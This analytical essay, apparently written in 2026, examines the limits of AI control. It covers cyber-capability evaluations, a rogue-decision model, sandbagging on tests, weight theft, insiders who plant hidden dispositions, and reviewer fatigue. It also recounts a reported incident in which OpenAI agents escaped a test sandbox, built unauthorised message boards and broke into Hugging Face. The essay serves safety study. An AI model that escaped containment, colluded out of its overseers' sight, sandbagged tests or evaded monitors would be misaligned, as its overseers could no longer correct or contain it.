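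In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of superintelligence that both arguments start from. They say that utopian and dystopian forecasts alike treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming independent actors. If they are right, the case against controlling superintelligence may be valid but have little bearing on the systems that companies will build.

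### What restricting options can still achieve

Carlsmith thinks that reliably restricting a full superintelligence's options looks "extremely challenging" without help from trusted AIs that are better than humans, and he is very sceptical of any safety plan that depends on doing so. He still sees several reasons not to give up on the approach.

Overseers can include AIs as well as humans. Developers might use trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability to build somewhat better trustworthy AIs, and repeat the process until they have overseers that can recognise superhuman strategies. Each step has to produce a trustworthy system, so this route depends on progress in alignment as well as control.

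A superintelligence would by definition be far better than humans at hacking and persuasion, but the defenders against it might include AI systems that are also better than humans. Whether it could beat them would depend on how much better it was than they were at the particular task.

Restrictions can also change what an AI chooses to do, even when they leave some dangerous options open. In Carlsmith's framework, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Suppose it assigns value S to a successful rogue attempt, F to a failed one and C to cooperating, and believes an attempt would succeed with probability p. It makes the attempt if pS + (1 − p)F > C, which means p must exceed (C − F)/(S − F).

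Suppose an AI values going rogue successfully at 100, failing at 0 and cooperating at 60. It then goes rogue only when its chance of success is above 60%. Safeguards that lower this chance from 90% to 50% would prevent the attempt altogether, even though they would stop only half of any attempts it made. If the AI values cooperating at only 5, the threshold is 5%, and it would still go rogue with the same safeguards in place.

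This benefit depends on the AI's motives, which control was supposed to make irrelevant. A developer counting on deterring a superintelligence needs to know something about what it values, including how much it dislikes failure. Carlsmith makes a similar point about rewarding AIs for cooperating. He thinks rewards can help with superintelligences only if their motives and opportunities are better than the worst case.

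Shlegeris thinks control would probably still reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" models. This is compatible with control weakening as models outgrow their overseers, because he doesn't claim that control would guarantee safety. The phrase could be defined more precisely to mean models whose strategies humans often could not foresee but trusted overseers could usually recognise. Monitoring would still catch many attacks by such a model.

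But developers would find it hard to tell whether a model was in this range. Carlsmith warns that an AI's abilities are likely to be uneven, so a system well short of superintelligence could already have strategies that humans cannot detect. Developers would have to examine the model's strongest relevant skill, because its average level would be a poor guide.

### Why inability is hard to establish

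A model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so, but a model that fails may have it too, because failure under the conditions of the test has many possible explanations. Carlsmith mentions several that involve no deceit: the evaluators may have a flawed benchmark, lack the right data to train the model to show the skill, or not know which skills to look for.

Capability tests may also have stopped too early. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AI Security Institute study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied, with no sign of a plateau. When a model fails a task in testing, this often shows only that it can't do the task within the test's computing budget. An agent that runs for weeks inside a company may have a far larger budget than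 any test allowed.

A more troubling explanation is that a scheming model recognised the test and failed on purpose. Evaluators can respond by training the model on the task, which puts pressure on it to reveal what it can do. This works best where success is easy to score, as in breaking into a network. It is harder to apply to skills such as deceiving colleagues over several months, which nobody can score quickly and reliably. This difficulty affects Anthropic's claims about whether its models can do covert work.

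Arguments that a model is unable to do something also risk being circular. A developer might argue that today's models are not yet good enough at recognising tests, or at failing convincingly, to fool the evaluators. That is another claim about what models cannot do, so it needs its own evidence, and it may stop being true at about the same time as the claims it supports.

Evaluators can rely less on the model's cooperation by predicting its abilities from its training data, the size of the training run and its performance on other tasks. A model that does much worse than predicted on one dangerous skill would deserve suspicion. But these predictions are imprecise, and a shortfall could also be a real weakness.

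A test of the safeguards also requires attackers at least as capable as the model they stand in for. Carlsmith notes that even an equally capable team could miss a route that the model would find. Evaluators can safely test a five-step attack by trying each step separately, or they can attack a copy of the real environment. But the copy may lack a feature that a more capable model would exploit, and evaluators who cannot foresee the attack will not know to include it.

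### How an inability premise expired in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks without human help. Its results between April and December 2026 show how quickly a claim that AI models lack an ability can become outdated.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
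| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Later version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Later version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Before April, no model had solved any of these networks. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first success, but said the institute could not be sure the model could attack well-defended systems. The model failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site.

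A month after that failure, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower. It also noted that large jumps in ability can happen without a new model release. A developer that repeats its tests only when a model gets a new name could miss such a jump.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that the two models beat it the first time they tried. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

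GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the next model in the table succeeded in every run it completed, so there was no gradual rise in the success rate to serve as a warning. A control argument that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been sound for that model but would have provided no assurance about its successor.

OpenAI's own ratings changed in the same way. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cyber ability. For GPT-6 Astra, it said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical", the level for models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model in November.

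The December result does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

Some of the missing safeguards would do little against a misaligned model, because they depend on the model's willingness to refuse. For example, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. A control argument cannot rely on those refusals, because it assumes that the model may not cooperate.

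A bigger reservation is that AISI's tests had no defenders. Control relies heavily on noticing and stopping attacks, and the results do not show whether the models could have avoided notice. A developer can no longer safely assume that models like these cannot compromise a hardened network, but it may still be able to show that its monitors would catch them trying. Showing this would require new tests with defenders present.

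AISI has also tried to measure the trend by estimating the length of cyber tasks, in human expert time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months.

The revision substantially shortens the estimate of how long a safety margin lasts. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's limit at 16 minutes. If a breach requires a skill that takes an expert eight hours, which is 30 times as long, models would reach it after about 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30). That would take 39 months at the older rate and 23 months at the newer one.

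Both estimates proved too slow. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI cautioned that six tasks are a small sample and that its trend line is not a prediction. It also said that the newest models were at the limit of what these tests could measure.

### How fast the gap may widen

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published much earlier dates for highly capable AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before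 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

If progress does run at twice its former pace, margins like the one calculated above would last half as long, so the 23 months would become less than a year. Evaluators would also have less time to use their evidence, since a test that takes five months to build could be obsolete by the time it is ready.

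The forecast warrants caution. Lifland and colleagues said they had published it quickly and might have made modelling errors, although they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. They could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, and several relied on figures Anthropic had reported about itself.

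The group has also been wrong in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A developer should probably treat the dates as very uncertain, which is a reason not to base a safety argument on a particular ability arriving late.

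Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but expect slower effects on society because people and organisations will take much longer to change. This delay does little to help control, because a model inside an AI company can outgrow its overseers before the rest of the economy has adapted.

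Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues therefore doubt forecasts of self-improving AI that rest mainly on tasks with verifiable answers.

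If they are right, the capability gap may open at very different times for different kinds of breach. Breaking into a network has a clear measure of success, so models may surpass their overseers at it early. Running a secret plan for months is open-ended, so a developer might be able to argue for longer that models can't do it. But judging whether another model has worked honestly on a long, complicated project is also open-ended, so AI reviewers may be weakest at the work where human overseers most need their help.

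## Stolen models, insiders and other human attackers

A capability gap gives a model an advantage over its overseers, but people can also invalidate a control argument, sometimes without help from a misaligned model.

A control argument covers a model running in a particular place. The developer's monitors, access limits and reviewers are separate from the model weights, so if someone copies the weights to another computer, the copy keeps all of the model's abilities but runs without any of these control measures. Lee and colleagues include this limit when they define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a given context of operation".

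Alignment is more likely than control to survive theft, because a stolen copy keeps whatever good dispositions are in the model's weights. A thief might be able to train them away, but that takes more work than escaping the developer's controls, which only requires running the copy elsewhere.

### Thieves

Running a model costs far less than training one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent for producing about 750 words. Someone who has stolen the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights might reveal it.

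After a theft, the developer's control argument may still be sound for every copy on its own machines, but it doesn't cover the thief's copy, which the developer cannot get back. RAND wrote that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Thieves also inherit any misalignment in the model they steal. If the model is a schemer, its new operators may know little about how or why the developer monitored it. A government would have good reason to build its own controls, but a criminal group would probably want to use the model immediately.

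Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, a process called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The new model may not share the original's hidden goals, but like a stolen model, it runs outside the original developer's controls.

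Know-how can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research methods can't be locked away like a single file, and that some can be passed on in a brief conversation. Securing model weights therefore only partly protects a developer's lead.

### Insiders

An insider can undermine control without stealing anything. Control assumes that safeguards are actually applied. An employee who exempts an agent from monitoring, or approves whatever it asks for, makes that assumption false for that agent, even though the company's procedures look unchanged.

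Suppose 300 employees have this kind of authority, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of abusing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If every exception needs two signatures, abuse takes at least two dishonest people. The chance that the 300 include at least two is about 4%, and they would still have to find each other. But the second signature adds little if the colleague signs without checking the request.

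Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights, but its February 2026 risk report places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its security standard. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer with no special skill might qualify.

In the introduction to its separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic excludes threats that involve deliberate human wrongdoing. This is a reasonable way to isolate the danger from the model itself. But a scheming model might have a human accomplice, and measures that stop either one alone might not stop both together. Evaluators could examine this by giving the attacking side one employee's permissions during a control test.

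Some people with useful access do not work for the developer. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach the weights.

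### People who plant a hidden disposition

Someone involved in training could deliberately give a model a hidden disposition, such as loyalty to a particular person. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic calls misalignment "engineered" if a person or an AI caused it on purpose.

In principle, this should weaken a control argument less than theft does, because the argument is already based on the assumption that the model may have terrible goals. Similarly, a bank that counts every drawer is protected against a dishonest clerk whether a criminal gang sent him or he turned dishonest on his own.

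A model may be unable to tell when an attack would succeed, but a planter who knows the controls could choose when the model attacks.

A planted disposition also weakens the case for trusted reviewers. Carlsmith allows developers to trust quite weak AI systems because they are unlikely to be capable of scheming. But a weak model can carry a disposition designed by a human who has already done the planning. Someone who tampered with the training data of both the main model and its monitor could make them fail together. A developer who relies on a weak monitor therefore needs evidence about how it was made, as well as evidence that it is weak.

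### Outsiders who turn an agent to other ends

An outsider may be able to redirect a working agent without touching its weights or training. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's conclusion that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into trying to break into about 30 organisations worldwide.

Control can work well against human attackers, because a measure that blocks a harmful action does so regardless of who wanted it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the operation in mid-September and disrupted it. It could do so because it could still monitor the group's use of the model. If the group had been running stolen weights on its own computers, Anthropic could not have monitored that use.

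A hijacked agent is difficult to catch because it acts with somebody's legitimate permissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes attackers using a customer's compromised account against that customer. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

Anthropic argues on economic grounds that one extreme version of this threat, in which someone hijacks an agent with special exemptions to work on biological weapons, is very unlikely. If criminals could reliably hijack such agents, they would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody has found them doing so. This is decent evidence against an easy, repeatable attack, but much weaker evidence against an attack by a government that needs to succeed only once and would keep quiet about it.

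### The security that developers have and the security they need

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale for weight security. Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
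| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report that the security company's chief executive co-wrote. It says the report identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. Those estimates were rough averages of expert opinion. A security level is therefore an informed judgement, and a developer cannot treat it as a measured failure rate.

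In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly level 4 security for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic began applying its own standard, ASL-3, to its most capable models that year. ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not governments that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that no leading developer, itself included, could keep such attackers out.

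On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) covers the report and Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

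Anthropic's objection affects the exact security level more than the main conclusion, since the company itself says it cannot keep out the most capable states. Anthropic also leaves sophisticated insiders out of the threats it claims to protect against, which fits Rosen's assessment because RAND's level 3 is meant to cover insider threats.

How much security a developer needs depends on who wants to steal its model. A model that could automate AI research would be valuable enough for a government to make stealing it a top priority, so its developer would need level 5 security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of 43 controls, aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan those years ahead. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If both dates are right, such a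 model will exist before developers can protect it at level 5.

Some of the people who wrote the RAND report now want the government involved, and propose a national sprint towards level 5 in an essay for IFP, an American think tank. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more and should be required to.

Better control inside a company has limited value while theft remains likely. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance this year that its controls are breached and, independently, a 5% chance that a state steals the weights. The chance of at least one of these events is about 6%. Making the controls ten times better reduces that combined chance only to about 5.1%, while halving the chance of theft reduces it to about 3.5%. The two events may not be equally harmful, but a developer with excellent monitors and level 3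 security has probably put too much effort into the monitors.

### Models that nobody controls

Many capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, so no developer controls them once they are released. A business that runs one can add monitors and access limits, but nobody can make every other user do the same. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, and says the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify restricting access.

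Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it closely and lets people use it without depending on one company's permission. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that an open letter that summer argued for the importance of open-weight models. But none of these benefits requires anyone to run the model safely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is helping it close the gap with the United States.

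A developer can also keep its weights private and still adopt no control measures, which gives a misaligned model much the same opportunities as releasing the weights publicly. However, a government could order that developer to change its practices, while it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public models by some months. In August, the security blogger thought the freely available GLM 5.3 was already equal to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, but this opinion was not based on a measurement. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the best existing models than behind the best public ones.

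This lag limits how long one company's controls can protect the world from a dangerous ability. Suppose a company develops a model that could cause a catastrophe, keeps it private for three months and then releases it under tight control. If an open-weight model matches it six months after the release, the company's controls have delayed uncontrolled access to the ability by nine months. In that time, the company or a government could use the controlled model to fix vulnerable software, or to make progress on alignment that other developers would adopt.

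Faster progress does not necessarily shorten this period. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its followers and then moves twice as fast as they do for a year. It makes 24 months of progress at the old pace while they make 12, so its lead grows to 18 months. The lead shrinks if the followers can also use AI to speed up their research, and it disappears if someone steals the leader's weights.

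According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone to build safeguards would fall behind, and that less responsible developers could then take the lead. Weak security undercuts this argument, because the leader's progress also speeds up any state or other attacker that can steal what it builds.

An uncontrolled model won't necessarily cause a disaster. It may be well aligned or lack the resources to do much damage, and defenders would have access to stronger AI. But a control argument about another company's model doesn't establish any of this. *The Singapore Consensus* also includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and making society more resilient in control research, which could help with models that no careful developer runs.

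### Whether security and control reinforce each other

Proponents can answer that much of this is a reason to do more control work, because many measures hinder both human thieves and escaping models. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days to copy. The company also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by both human and AI insiders.

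This is a good reply for the developer's own premises. A company that assumes its AI agents are hostile has to remove excessive permissions and record who did what, which also gives dishonest employees fewer opportunities. But this only partly helps, because an employee may be able to raise the speed limit even if a model can't, and internal measures can't control a copy of the model that has already left.

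Anthropic expects the incentive to steal model weights to grow as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to access a model's abilities in other ways.

Another reply is that deliberate sabotage needs someone with both the skill and the motive. Very few people could plant a subtle disposition in a leading model without colleagues noticing, and most of them would not want to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic relies partly on this lack of motive when it rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low.

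Mowshowitz objects that a saboteur need not intend the worst result. Someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose, such as spying or commercial advantage, and cause far more harm than planned. His objection seems right, because motives for modest wrongdoing are much more common than motives for catastrophe. The saboteur would still need skill, however.

However, AI is reducing the skill that some attacks require. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Breaking into a company falls far short of reaching its model weights or corrupting its training. But a developer who relies on capable attackers being rare is making another claim about what people and models cannot do, and has to retest it whenever the tools improve.

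## When the organisation running the controls fails

People can invalidate a control argument without meaning any harm, for instance by leaving a monitor off or letting a test continue after an alert. The argument assumes that developers apply their control measures, and in 2026 this proved false for some uses at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How a human controller fails

Safety engineers have long studied accidents in which no component broke. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on independently written programs with John Knight, models safety as a control loop. A controller acts on a system, receives feedback about it and acts again. An accident happens when the loop stops keeping the system within safe limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply Leveson's method to AI. The controllers they consider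 are people, such as the staff of a company that runs an AI service, who can restrict the system or shut it down. Those people can fail in several ways:

| What a controller needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Suitable rules | Nobody has set any, they are too vague to apply, or they date from a time of weaker systems |
| Rules that last | The organisation relaxes them after a quiet period |
| Speed | The system acts faster than people can respond |
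| Willingness to act | The organisation depends on the system too heavily to switch it off |
| An accurate picture of the system | People misjudge its abilities or goals, or do not notice that it has changed |
| Feedback | Information about the system is wrong, late or missing |

Organisations relax their rules because they take a lack of accidents as proof that the rules were unnecessary. But a company with a one in five chance of a serious accident each year still has about an even chance of going three years without one (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

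An organisation may be unwilling to act because switching a system off could reduce revenue, interrupt a service that people rely on or draw objections from investors. Managers who have staked their reputations on the system may also find it hard to admit that anything is wrong. Barrett and colleagues add that people who cannot react in time must predict what the system will do and act beforehand, which is difficult with a complex AI system.

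Their list is a set of prompts for analysts, without estimates of how often each failure happens. They tried it only on a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chats. They also left out the layers of management above the controller, where some of the failures of 2026 happened.

### Attention and skill

Good rules and full feedback help little if the overseer has stopped paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked that summer.

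Reviewers' attention is the first thing to fail. When an agent keeps asking for permission and almost every request is harmless, the person reviewing them eventually approves requests without reading them. People also tend to accept even wrong suggestions from a machine, and do so more readily if they see the suggestion before forming their own view. Because agents produce plans and code faster than anyone can read them, reviewers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), who found that experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An agent could present a harmless-looking plan and write code that passes its tests while still hiding something in its work.

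Operators' skill fades more slowly. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to take over in the rare, difficult cases it can't handle.

Some of the clearest figures come from a study of doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, cited by Mitchell and colleagues). In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused part of the decline, but a loss of about a fifth is large for experienced specialists.

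The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about professional reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Most people in these studies used AI for their own work, and none had the job of catching a hostile agent.

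Poor oversight can also affect training. If a developer trains an agent on human approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then find it even easier to approve bad work. This can happen even if neither the developer nor the model intends to deceive anyone.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly. This is a good argument about ordinary users, but a weaker one about an AI company's own reviewers, whom the company can select, train and test.

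Mitchell and colleagues suggest safeguards for human reviewers, such as enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

If a reviewer checks 200 actions a day and one action in 100,000 is a real attack, the reviewer will see an attack about once every 500 working days, which is too rarely to stay alert or learn from mistakes. If the company plants an error in one action out of 100, the reviewer sees two a day. A reviewer who catches all 150 errors planted over 75 working days probably misses fewer than 2% of such errors, by the rule of three. But this figure applies only to errors like the planted ones, and a real attacker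 would try something different.

Such tests have drawbacks. They are a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to look for planted errors and little else. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and its accompanying technical report give the dates of the warnings and OpenAI's responses.

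| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that the service had been under an intruder's control | Took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
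| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led responders to the agents | Stopped the tests, linked the agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

The breach came about 46 days after the first sighting and 14 days after the June alert. OpenAI then took another nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible, by which time the victim had already announced the intrusion four days earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI's monitoring was clearly inadequate.

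At least two groups at OpenAI knew about the message board early enough for the company to act. One had seen an agent use it in May, and the responders to the June alert had also found it. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the board existed or understand its significance.

Leveson warns that after an accident, organisations often fix what triggered it and leave the conditions that allowed it. OpenAI's repairs in early July fit this description. The company fixed the flaws it had found, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. But the agents were still inclined to look for such channels, and they had built a new board by the day after testing resumed.

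The delay may also have made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents rose during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The run also rewarded some attempts to cheat by searching for hidden files or probing system settings. If someone had stopped the training in May to investigate, the model might have shown less of this behaviour in the July test.

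OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The July version may not have done as well, since OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who investigated the June alert let the test continue.

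OpenAI has promised changes to monitoring and response. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

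The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes because it makes stopping the default. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, an equally uncertain responder would have to stop it if the alert counted as severe.

A large group of agents can still do a lot in half an hour. In July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of nearly 300 every half-hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. Until then, the rule also depends on keeping false alarms rare. If nine in ten severe alerts are false, staff who have to decide within 30 minutes may get used to dismissing them.

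In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers had found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to watch its internal agents. In response, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every test and every reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

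### What outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had planned for two days but twice invited the investigators back, gave them more data when they asked and let them question its researchers. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing.

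The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an investigation needs. The team at OpenAI had some of it:

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
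| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The outside investigation was limited most by its scope. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's internal investigation and its plans for repair. Most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

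OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote, and they paraphrased others. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

They also describe a less formal pressure. They worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and this worry influenced their judgement during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. But even an honest investigator has a reason to be gentle if they need a company's permission to return.

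The three investigators also had more material than they could read in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Anyone who investigates a large incident quickly will have to either rely on AI they cannot fully trust or leave most of the evidence unread.

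### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's largest known lapse involved a safeguard against human misuse, the filters that block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026.

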